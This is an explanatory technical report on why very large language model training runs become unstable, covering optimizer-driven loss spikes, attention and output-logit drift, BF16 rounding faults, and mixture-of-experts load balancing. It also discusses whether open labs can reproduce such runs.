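# Technical problems that appear when training very large AI models, and whether open labs can solve them

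## What happens in a large training run, and what is said to go wrong as models grow?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The network is in effect a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and changes the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. For years, developers have built more capable models largely by using more parameters, more text and more chips.

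Groups that train a model larger than any before it often report problems they didn't have with smaller models. The prediction error jumps in the middle of a run that had been going well, or parts of the network stop learning. Chips fail, and a few return wrong arithmetic without raising an error. If every increase in size brings new problems, the builders of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, have know-how that outsiders must rediscover. If the problems are already known and are just more expensive to deal with in larger models, money and published papers should help outsiders a lot.

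### One training step

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient example because the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the model and published many of its settings in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each training step begins with a batch of text that software has already split into tokens from a fixed list of about 128,000. DeepSeek increased the batch size during training to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens, roughly the text of 700 novels.

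In the forward pass, each token becomes a list of 7,168 numbers, which passes through 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the 128,000 possible next tokens. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

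The batch contains the true next token, so the software can now compute the loss. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true token, and the loss for the batch is the average over its tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. If it gave every true token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69. A loss of zero would require the model to predict every token with certainty, which is impossible with ordinary text.

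Next comes the backward pass. Working from the last layer to the first, the software applies the chain rule of calculus and obtains a gradient for every parameter: the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. The optimizer then turns gradients into updates. In its simplest form the rule is

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient.

AdamW, for years the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale that parameter's update. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the update across the matrix's directions. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4-Pro and kept AdamW for a few components, including the input and output tables. It held the learning rate at 0.0002 for most of the run and cut it to a tenth of that near the end.

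V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, so even at the largest batch size the run took about 350,000 steps. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the steps cannot run in parallel, and a bad update affects every step after it.

V4-Pro is too large to train on one chip. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, as the podcaster Dwarkesh points out in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*. Software has to divide both the parameters and the batch over a large cluster, whose chips exchange partial results within every step.

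The process described so far is pre-training, which uses most of the text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the optimizer raises the probability of the better ones. During reinforcement learning, one piece of software runs the model to generate text and another trains it. The two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, a problem called training–inference mismatch.

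### Experts, number formats and checkpoints

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, or about 3 percent. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks called experts. In nearly all layers, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. V4-Pro has 384 such experts per layer, of which a token uses six, plus one shared expert that processes every token. This design gives the model a very large number of parameters while needing only as much compute per token as a much smaller model, but the router must also be trained.

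Chips store all these numbers with limited precision. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number, BF16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, but makes rounding coarser. FP8 has so few bits that it comes in two variants, which NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* describes. One uses three bits for a number's digits and can represent values up to 448, while the other uses two and can represent values up to 57,344.

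Rounding matters most in long sums. If you start at zero in BF16 and repeatedly add 1, the total stops at 256, because the next number that BF16 can represent is 258 and 257 rounds back down. Training consists largely of adding up many small numbers, so engineers mix number formats. For V4's experts, DeepSeek sent gradients between chips in BF16 to reduce traffic and added them up in FP32.

The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. After a fault, the engineers can roll back to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. These copies are large. V4-Pro's parameters alone would take up 6.4 terabytes at four bytes each.

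### What a run costs

A short formula gives the arithmetic in a training run:

C = 6ND

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of operations. The six has a simple origin, which the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), sets out in an appendix. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs twice as much, because the software needs gradients with respect to the parameters and also with respect to the values that flow between layers. Two plus four makes six. For V4-Pro:

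6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The rule leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight model for computer code, derives these for standard attention as 6SdL operations per token, where S is the length of the text sequence, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. With V4-Pro's width and depth, standard attention would add under 4 percent to the rule's 6N operations per token at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, where DeepSeek began. At a million tokens, where it finished, the addition would be nearly nine times 6N. DeepSeek designed a compressed form of attention to avoid most of this extra computation, so neither figure describes the real run, but the run took at least 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

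According to a Linköping University lecture on training (2025), Meta's Llama 3 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train. One A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, would need about 71,600 days for that at 40 percent of its top speed. On the same assumptions, V4-Pro would take about 870,000 chip-days, or nearly three months on 10,000 A100s. Newer chips are several times faster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from 2025, at around $200 million.

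At such prices a lab cannot find good settings by trial and error at full size. Testing every combination of three values for each of five settings would take 243 runs and cost about $49 billion at Epoch's figure. Labs instead experiment on small models and apply the results to larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. They also note that the experiments together now cost more than the final run. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says labs spend this much because they want to be sure they have the algorithm right before they commit to the long run.

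*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, makes it a rule to change nothing in a working recipe unless a test shows that the change helps. The team still had to restart its main run after 1 trillion of 11 trillion tokens. A lab that lost the same fraction of V4-Pro's run would waste more computation than it took to train Llama 3 8B.

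### The claim in its weak and strong forms

Developers describe mathematical problems, hardware failures and programming mistakes. A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss; if the run never recovers, it has diverged. In an MoE model, the router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others too little text to learn from. Rounding errors can push every update in the same direction. On the hardware side, an interruption is any event that forces the job to stop and restart. Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, can do more harm because nobody knows to roll back. Hugging Face's team also ran into programming mistakes in the code that splits matrices across several chips.

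The weak form of the claim about scale is that known problems like these become more frequent and more costly as models grow. For hardware, this follows almost directly from the number of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails on average once in five years and that one failure stops the whole job. A job on 1,000 chips then stops about every 44 hours, and a job on 100,000 equally reliable chips stops about every 26 minutes.

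The strong form of the claim is that new kinds of problem appear at each size, that developers cannot foresee them all, and that they must solve them before the new capability can exist. Dwarkesh draws a comparison to ageing. Some people who hope to cure it argue that old people die in about five ways, so five cures would nearly solve the problem. He asks whether training runs also fail in about five ways, or whether each new scale brings new kinds of failure. The unnamed practitioner he had talked to expected new kinds to keep appearing, because there are so many ways to go wrong even in handling rounding. Much of their conversation was hearsay about other companies' failed runs, so it is weak evidence for either answer.

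Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. The run needed more chips than any one cluster had, so the team had to train across several. He wanted better fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase. His remarks support the claim that larger runs bring new problems, but they give weaker support to the claim that nobody could foresee them, because OpenAI made several very large trial runs beforehand to reduce the risk and Tootoonchian was naming the next obstacle in advance.

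Each part of the strong form can thus be true without the others. A problem may be new at full size but foreseeable, if engineers can provoke it in a small model, for instance by setting the learning rate too high. If the lab can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue, losing only a week, even a problem that surprises everyone may not stop the run. "Must solve" is the most demanding part, because it is true only if the lab can't get by with a clumsy workaround that just takes more time and money.

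The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a new kind of problem. Any problem can look old if it is filed under "rounding" or "broken chips", or new if it is described in enough detail. A more useful test is whether a remedy already existed. If a lab can get by with a published technique or more spare chips, the problem is an old one that has become more expensive. If the lab has to invent a remedy, the problem is new in the sense that matters to later labs. By this test, the two forms of the claim can overlap. In the illustration above, if a restart takes half an hour, the job on 100,000 chips makes no progress at all, so the lab needs a recovery method that no smaller job required, even though the fault is familiar.

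### What "open" and "reproduction" mean

Later groups depend on what earlier ones publish. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with the logs of the run. In this report, an open lab publishes the weights of its main models, and a fully open lab publishes the data and code too. V4-Pro is open-weight. DeepSeek's report gives the architecture, the main settings and two fixes for unstable training, but it describes the training text too broadly for anyone to assemble the same collection, listing only categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents.

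The difference matters because downloading a model gives people its capability but not the skill that produced it. People who have V4-Pro's weights can run and adapt the model without ever having seen a loss spike. Written reports help more, but Hugging Face complains that they show what worked and leave out the night-time debugging, which is the part another lab would need.

"Reproduction" is an equally loose term. Hugging Face's own projects cover much of its range, from matching a model's capabilities to rebuilding part of the procedure used to make one. After OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, Hugging Face started a collaboration to train an open counterpart, BLOOM, with 175 billion parameters. Dozens of people spent a year building the software, the tokenizer and the collection of text. StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, was an attempt to match the coding ability of OpenAI's Codex. Open-R1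 aimed to rebuild part of a procedure that DeepSeek had used for its reasoning model R1.

Here, "reproduction" on its own means a model that matches another model's capability. An exact reproduction repeats a training run with the same data, code and settings. Even this seldom gives identical parameters, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. In BF16, 256 + 1 + 1 equals 256 when added from left to right, but 258 when the two ones are added first. Two runs will therefore drift apart if their chips add gradients in whatever order they arrive. DeepSeek wrote routines that keep the order constant, partly so that its engineers could find the numerical causes of loss spikes.

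A lab has far more freedom if it only has to match a model's capability. It can use different data, a different architecture and a different number of parameters, as long as its model does as well on the same tests. How much a match shows about the lab's ability depends on when it happens. A lab that matches a three-year-old model has faster chips than the original builders had and can read three years of other people's solutions, so its success is only weak evidence that it could have solved the same problems first.

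## Why does a stable recipe become unstable in a larger model?

While Google was training PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, the loss spiked many times. After each spike, the engineers returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike, so the text in those batches could not have caused the spikes on its own. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) interpret the spikes as the result of a particular batch combined with the state of the run when that batch arrived.

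Working at Meta, whose engineers had also resorted to restarts for the model OPT-175B, they tried to reproduce the spikes with different chips, code and text. They trained four models:

| Parameters | Layers | Batch size (text samples) | Learning rate (approx.) | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 2,048 | 0.0001 | no explosive divergence |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | 0.0001 | no explosive divergence |
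| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 0.00006 | moderate instability |
| 546 billion | 108 | 65,536 | 0.00002 | severe, repeated spikes |

All four runs used AdamW with the same internal constants. A lower learning rate normally makes training more stable, yet the largest model had the lowest learning rate and the worst loss spikes. Its loss usually fell back within a dozen or so steps without intervention. For some spikes the team had to skip batches, as Google had, and late in the run the loss sometimes stayed high after a spike. Scale clearly matters, but depth, width and batch size all grew with the number of parameters, so these four runs can't isolate which aspect of scale caused the instability.

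### When gradients stop being noisy

Molybog and colleagues blame the optimizer. Call a parameter's gradient g, and AdamW's running averages of the gradient and of its square m and v. Leaving aside weight decay (a gentle pull on the parameters towards zero) and a correction that matters only in the first steps, their settings amount to

m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g

v = 0.95 × (old v) + 0.05 × g²

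update = m / (√v + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁸

This update replaces the raw gradient in the basic training rule. The constant ε prevents division by zero and normally has no other effect.

Without ε, the update depends on how consistent the gradients are and hardly at all on how large they are. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, the positive and negative values largely cancel in m, but the squares in v cannot cancel, so the update is usually well below 1 in size. If the gradient g is the same at every step, m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so the update is exactly 1 or −1, even if g is tiny.

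In a healthy run, noise from the random choice of text keeps successive gradients different. Molybog and colleagues propose that large models lose this noise in some layers. The early layers learn good features and their gradients shrink, eventually far below ε. Because ε then dominates the denominator, the updates fall almost to zero and the layer stops changing. With the layer frozen and very large batches averaging out most of the noise, its gradient is nearly the same at every step. The ratio m/√v therefore moves towards 1 or −1 for every parameter in the layer. This goes unnoticed because ε still keeps the actual updates tiny.

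Meanwhile the other layers keep learning. Eventually the frozen features no longer fit some batch, and the early layer's gradient jumps above ε. For example, a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ has an update of about 0.01. One batch with a gradient of 10⁻⁷ raises that to about 0.31, thirty times as large, and the same happens across the layer at once. This change worsens the loss, which produces larger gradients, which push the updates further towards full size. Once the gradients vary widely from step to step, they are noisy again, and the layer usually recovers.

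Larger models tend to be deeper and to be trained with bigger batches. Deep networks tend to have weaker gradients in their early layers, and big batches make consecutive gradients more alike. The team's measurements fit this explanation fairly well. In the 546-billion-parameter model, the overall size of the gradients in four layers was below ε, and around the spikes the gradients of early layers began to explode one step before the loss did. In the models that spiked, updates in some layers clustered around two opposite values. The team could not find such layers in the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models.

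*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) independently supports the first half of the chain. In experiments with much smaller models, it found that gradients shrink as models grow, until the usual ε is too large and the updates become too small.

The explanation of the explosion itself is less certain. Molybog and colleagues argue that an update made only of plus and minus signs is nearly at right angles to the gradient in a space with billions of dimensions, so it hardly reduces the loss. This holds only if a small share of the entries dominates the gradient. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its signs is about 0.8 in any number of dimensions, so the two are closely aligned. A whole layer suddenly taking steps many times larger than before may be enough to cause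 the explosion. Molybog and colleagues also had no comparison run with a different kind of optimizer, which they say would be needed to confirm the theory.

Their theory explains why Google's trick worked. Skipping a batch removes the trigger for the explosion, but the layer remains prone to another, and they report that spikes become more frequent later in a run. The other remedies they list all have drawbacks. A lower learning rate or a smaller batch slows training, and a smaller ε works poorly with low-precision number formats. They had some early success with monitoring the updates and resetting the optimizer's averages when the two clusters appeared, though only in high-precision runs.

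Small models have such events too. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size. The loss showed only small bumps, which are easy to miss on a chart. Setting the abnormal gradients to zero in the 60-million-parameter model made it predict text slightly better, so those gradients had done some harm.

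A gradient spike does lasting harm because it stays in the optimizer's running averages after the gradient has returned to normal. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the average of the gradient took about 50 steps to recover, and the average of its square took more than 200. They used a decay factor of 0.999 for the squares, which means a gradient's weight in the average takes nearly 700 steps to fall by half. With the 0.95 that Meta used, it takes 14. Part of the difference between stable and unstable recipes may therefore be how quickly a spike fades from these averages.

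### Attention that settles on one token

Other instabilities start in a particular part of the network. In an attention layer, the software computes three lists of numbers for each token, known as its query, key and value. The attention logit between token i and token j is

z = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of each list. Softmax turns a token's logits into weights, and the layer uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the tokens' values.

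When the attention logits are close together, the layer blends information from many tokens. If one logit exceeds the others by 10, its token gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other, and the layer in effect copies that token's value. This state tends to last because a small change in the logits then barely changes the weights, so hardly any gradient passes back through the softmax to correct the queries and keys.

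Researchers training a 22-billion-parameter image model met this problem and published a remedy in 2023. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. They found that the query and key vectors had grown longer but were no better aligned than before. Logits grow quickly because each one is the product of a query and a key. If training doubles the weights that produce both, the logits quadruple.

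Their experiments also show that, without a remedy, the learning rate at which training diverges falls as the model grows. A team that reuses a good learning rate from a small model can therefore exceed this limit on a larger one, even with the same recipe.

The image model's builders solved the problem with QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. Each list of d numbers then has length √d, so no logit can exceed d/√d = √d. For lists of 64 numbers, the maximum is 8. Many implementations add trainable scale factors, which can raise this ceiling, but it no longer depends on the length of the raw queries and keys. With QK-norm, Wortsman and colleagues could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, 3,000 times the rate Meta had used for its 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning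 rate than smaller ones, and adding layers increased the sensitivity faster than making the layers wider.

The Chinese lab Moonshot used a different method, QK-Clip, to train its 2025 model Kimi K2. During training, QK-Clip rescales the weights that produce queries and keys and leaves the attention formula unchanged, as *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes. Suppose an engineer wants no logit above 100, and the largest logit in one part of the network has reached 400. Halving both sets of weights divides every logit in that part by four, which brings the largest back to 100. The logits keep their order, but attention becomes less sharp.

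### Output logits that drift

A related problem arises at the very end of the network. The output layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get the logit yᵢ for token i, the software multiplies row i with the network's final list of numbers, h, and adds up the products. If t is the true next token, the loss is

L = −ln pₜ = ln Z − yₜ, where Z is the sum of exp(yⱼ) over the vocabulary

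Adding the same number to every logit raises ln Z and yₜ by the same amount and leaves L unchanged, so the loss does not constrain the overall level of the logits.

PaLM's developers found that the level could run away during training, and they added a penalty called z-loss:

total loss = L + λ (ln Z)², with λ = 10⁻⁴

If all logits are zero and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, ln Z is 11.8 and the penalty is a negligible 0.014. If every logit then shifts down by 300, the penalty becomes 8.3, several times the loss of a well-trained model, which gives the optimizer a strong signal to raise the logits again. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the drift in a model of only 2.4 million parameters, whose logits became very negative towards the end of training, and z-loss fixed it. Weight decay also worked in the larger models they tried. PaLM's developers had to devise a remedy, which later teams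 could copy as one line of mathematics.

The loss doesn't depend on the overall level, so for years it was unclear why the drift does any harm. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) offers an answer based on experiments with models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It focuses mainly on what it calls time bombs, runs that look healthy for most of their length and then diverge permanently.

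One of their comparisons trained two 404-million-parameter models at different learning rates, each on 96 billion tokens of text, or about 240 tokens per parameter. Their losses were almost identical for most of training, but then the loss of the model with the higher rate began to climb and never came down. In further tests at 28 million parameters, shorter runs ended before the instability appeared. Training length is therefore a risk in itself, and frontier runs are long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, or 21 per total parameter.

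The drift begins with how AdamW updates the output table. For one token of text, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that vocabulary token, minus 1 if it is the correct token. The probabilities sum to 1, and 1 is subtracted once, so the gradients sum to 0. If a three-token vocabulary has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token is correct, the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Plain gradient descent would raise the first logit by as much as it lowered the other two combined, so the average logit would not change.

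AdamW, however, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by that parameter's usual gradient size, and rare tokens usually have small gradients. If the usual sizes in the example were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the updates would be −1, 1 and 2. They sum to 2, so the average row of the table shifts. These shifts can add up over hundreds of thousands of steps, and a higher learning rate makes each one larger. Earlier researchers had traced the drift to this division.

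With exact arithmetic, a shift common to all rows would not matter. It changes all logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. The gradients that flow back into the rest of the network also stay the same, because the shift is multiplied by the sum of the logit gradients, which is zero.

BF16 rounds numbers more coarsely as they get larger. Neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. If two tokens should have logits of 0.0 and 0.9, the second should be e⁰·⁹, or about 2.5 times, as likely as the first. If the drift adds 300 to both, the logits should be 300.0 and 300.9, but BF16 has no number between 300 and 302, so both round to 300 and the tokens become equally likely. Softmax routines subtract the largest logit before exponentiating, which prevents overflow but can't recover the difference already lost to rounding.

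Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the output layer's precision. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and counted how many runs out of five became time bombs. In the table, "pure BF16" means that the output layer's weights and optimizer averages were also in BF16. "Mixed" is the common practice of keeping these in FP32 and multiplying in BF16. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

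| Peak learning rate | Pure BF16 | Mixed | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but caused no harm there. In the BF16 runs, the gap between the computed logits and an FP32 recalculation widened by orders of magnitude before each failure. This is good evidence that rounding makes logit growth harmful, at least in these small models.

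Computing the output layer in FP32 fixes the instability, but it slows down one of the largest multiplications in the network and doubles the memory needed for the logits. The team therefore tried using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum to train this layer. This optimizer keeps a running average of the gradient but doesn't divide it by the usual gradient size, so updates that should sum to zero still do. With this change, the 404-million-parameter model remained stable at the highest learning rate tested, where every AdamW version failed, including one that combined better tuning with z-loss.

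SGD needed a heavier running average than usual (a momentum of 0.99 instead of 0.9) to learn fast enough, and with a pure BF16 output layer it ended at a noticeably higher loss than z-loss did. SGD also did better in the 1.4-billion-parameter comparison, but that comparison had only one run per method.

All the low-overhead remedies in the study kept the rounding error small, which the study interprets as a sign that they share a mechanism. This is weaker evidence than the precision test, because any method that keeps logits small also keeps their rounding errors small. The study also warns that unusually high learning rates may not faithfully reproduce the spikes seen in large runs.

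### What skipping a batch can achieve

The same study tested the method Google had used on PaLM on fast spikes, from which the loss can recover, in models with 162 million parameters. The team skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored the optimizer to an earlier state, but new spikes soon followed. Leaving out the 0.2 percent of tokens with the worst losses removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

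One prediction at the peak of a spike shows that the text itself had little to do with the spike. The context ended with "The Command", and the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model gave the unrelated fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on this token was 610, compared with about 11 for a model that gives every token equal probability. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Other small changes to the context often had the same effect, and no sensible filtering rule would have caught this sentence in advance.

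Changing the network helped much more. Normalization layers rescale the numbers passing between parts of the network, and in the models with fast spikes, these layers had no trainable scale factors. When Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues added the scale factors and repeated five runs with the same random seeds, all five trained smoothly.

This is consistent with PaLM's experience. Google's engineers avoided each spike by skipping batches, but they had to do it repeatedly. Skipping batches may still be the sensible choice for a lab in the middle of an expensive run, because it loses only a few hundred steps each time and lets the lab finish the model without knowing the cause.

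### Rounding errors inside attention

Rounding can also cause trouble in software that engineers have little reason to suspect. Ordinary attention on N tokens produces an N × N table of logits, which takes a lot of memory. FlashAttention, which most large training runs use in some version, avoids storing the whole table by processing it block by block in the chip's fastest memory. It fuses several operations into one and keeps many of the results in BF16.

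For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had reported that the loss exploded after several thousand steps when they combined FlashAttention with BF16. Training was stable with either FP32 or the slower standard attention. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) found the cause by replaying the same batches in every run and replacing one part of the calculation at a time. Using standard attention in the second layer alone was enough to keep training stable, as was computing the attention output in FP32 for six of the model's twelve attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer.

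The failure was traced to rounding errors in an addition. Before exponentiating, the softmax routine subtracts the largest logit in each row, so the largest becomes exp(0), or exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the largest logit, they all get a weight of 1, and the routine adds their values without scaling them down. In the head that failed, the values at certain positions were mostly negative, and rounding tended to shift their sums in the same direction. For instance, it changed an exact sum of −4.70399 to −4.71875.

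An error of 0.015 mattered here because the errors tended to have the same sign, so they did not cancel out. The changes they caused in the weights pointed in nearly the same direction for different tokens and different steps. These changes accumulated until the weights grew abnormally large and the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao fixed the problem by subtracting a different number whenever there is a tie, so that no exponential equals exactly 1. Softmax gives the same output regardless of the number subtracted, so the model is unchanged in exact arithmetic. GPT-2 then trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion. Qiu and Yao note that they explained one failure in one model.

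A year later, *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* reported a slower failure in the newer FlashAttention-3. A model with 450 million parameters trained normally for 25 billion tokens before its gradients grew a thousandfold. Its final loss was 0.2 higher than that of an identical model with FP32 attention. The software raised no error, and a trial run of 20 billion tokens would not have revealed the problem.

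In one experiment, researchers froze a model after 33.6 billion tokens of training and recomputed the backward pass of two of its 24 attention layers in FP32, leaving everything else identical. The overall gradient shrank more than a hundredfold, which showed that nearly all of the original gradient had been numerical error.

Part of the error came from a known rounding fault in the forward pass. The rest resembles the problem in the output layer, since it also involves a sum that should be zero. Adding the same amount to all of a token's attention logits doesn't change the attention weights, so the gradients for those logits must sum to zero. To get the query's gradient, the routine multiplies each logit's gradient by its key and adds the results, which cancels any part that all the keys share. If the gradients are rounded to BF16 first, they no longer sum exactly to zero, and some of the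 shared part remains.

Chen, Dong and colleagues give an example with four keys that all have 65,536 as their first entry. The gradients for the four logits are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which sum to zero. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. Multiplied by 65,536 and by the attention formula's scale factor of 1/8, this gives −24 instead of 0. Such errors do more damage late in training, because the keys grow while attention concentrates on single tokens and the true gradient shrinks.

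The experiment also suggests that large attention logits can result from training problems, though they are usually thought to cause them. At 33.6 billion tokens, the typical logit in the worst layer was about 51,000 with FlashAttention-3 and 7 with FP32 attention. The two runs differed only in how the software computed attention, so rounding errors must have driven the logits up. Larger logits came with larger keys, which magnified the errors. In such a run, QK-Clip would limit the logits without correcting the gradients that increase them.

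A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that the arithmetic is right. With only the known fault in the forward pass repaired, the run finished with small gradients and a loss just 0.01 to 0.02 above that of the FP32 run. But the typical logit in the same layer had reached 49,000, and in the affected layers the error in the query gradient was about twice the size of the gradient.

GProj, the full repair, restores the zero sum after rounding. It matched the final loss of FP32 attention and made each training step 4.7 percent longer, compared with 33 percent for an optimized FP32 version. The tests covered one model size and one generation of Nvidia chips. The code that Qiu and Yao released had worked in their own model, but in this one training stalled within the first few billion tokens because some numbers became too small for the format.

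According to Chen, Dong and colleagues, Moonshot switched to keeping the attention output in FP32 when it trained Kimi K3, a much larger model released in 2026. This removes the forward-pass error but doesn't change the backward-pass rounding.

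## What new instabilities do trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models show?

The failures described so far can also occur in dense models. An MoE model also has routers, which make all-or-nothing decisions, so a tiny change in a score can send a token to a different expert with entirely different parameters. DeepSeek, StepFun and Arcee AI all published reports on large MoE models in 2026, and all three had problems in the MoE layers.

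### How the router spreads tokens over experts

When a token enters an MoE layer as a list of numbers x, the router compares it with a list of weights wᵢ for each expert i:

sᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The software then adds the outputs of the highest-scoring experts, weighting each in proportion to its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces σ with another function but otherwise works the same way.

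This procedure tends to reinforce itself. An expert that receives many tokens gets more training, so its outputs become more useful and the optimizer raises its scores, while an expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient and can't improve. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives an extreme example from a small model with 512 experts per layer, where each token uses 26. In a run without a balancing method, one layer ended up using the equivalent of 28 experts, and its busiest expert received 19.7 times its fair share of tokens. That is the maximum possible load (512/26), so every token was going to that expert. Yet after a billion tokens of training, the loss was only 0.04 higher than in the best balanced run.

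An uneven load also wastes time. V4-Pro selects 6 of its 384 routed experts for each token, so with a balanced load each expert processes 1.56 percent of the tokens, or about 1.5 million in the largest batches. An expert with four times that share processes 6.25 percent, or 5.9 million. If each chip held one expert, the layer's expert computation would take four times as long as with a balanced load. The other chips would be idle for about three quarters of that time, because the next layer needs the results of all the experts. If each chip held eight experts and only one of them was overloaded, the computation would take about 37 percent longer than with a balanced load.

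One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

balance loss = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …)

Here fᵢ is expert i's load relative to its fair share, Pᵢ is its average share of the router's scores, and α is a small weight. If four experts have equal loads and equal scores, the sum is 1. If one expert gets every token and 70 percent of the total score, the sum is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. The loads are counts, which have no gradient, so the optimizer reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of busy experts. These gradients compete with those that improve prediction. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, a strong balance loss spread the tokens widely but made the model worse at predicting text.

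DeepSeek therefore relies mainly on a method that needs no gradients. When selecting experts for a token, the software adds a bias to each expert's score. After every step, the bias rises by 0.001 if the expert received less than its fair share of tokens and falls by 0.001 if it received more. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.60 and 0.55 and biases of −0.04 and 0.03. Their totals are 0.56 and 0.58, so the token goes to the second expert. The software still weights that expert's output by its original score of 0.55, so the bias affects only the selection. DeepSeek also adds a balance loss with α = 0.0001 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

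Biases can be slow to offset differences in the router's scores. If the router scores one expert 0.1 higher than another for every token, their biases have to move 0.1 apart, which takes at least 50 steps. Hernanz (2026) surveys recent models in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* and notes that the biases sometimes never catch up. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used both biases and a balance loss, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times its share by 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the ratio stayed near 1.2. DeepSeek V4 uses a fixed formula instead of learned routing in its first three layers, assigning experts by each token's number in the vocabulary.

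Some chips can be overloaded at a given moment even when the load is well balanced over a whole batch. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's report on the model, describes an extra balance loss that adds up the loads of all the experts on a group of chips.

### When experts choose their tokens

Expert-choice routing balances the load more directly. Each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, so every expert gets the same load. However, as Dwarkesh explains in his notes on failed runs, this breaks causality, because what the model computes for one token can depend on later tokens.

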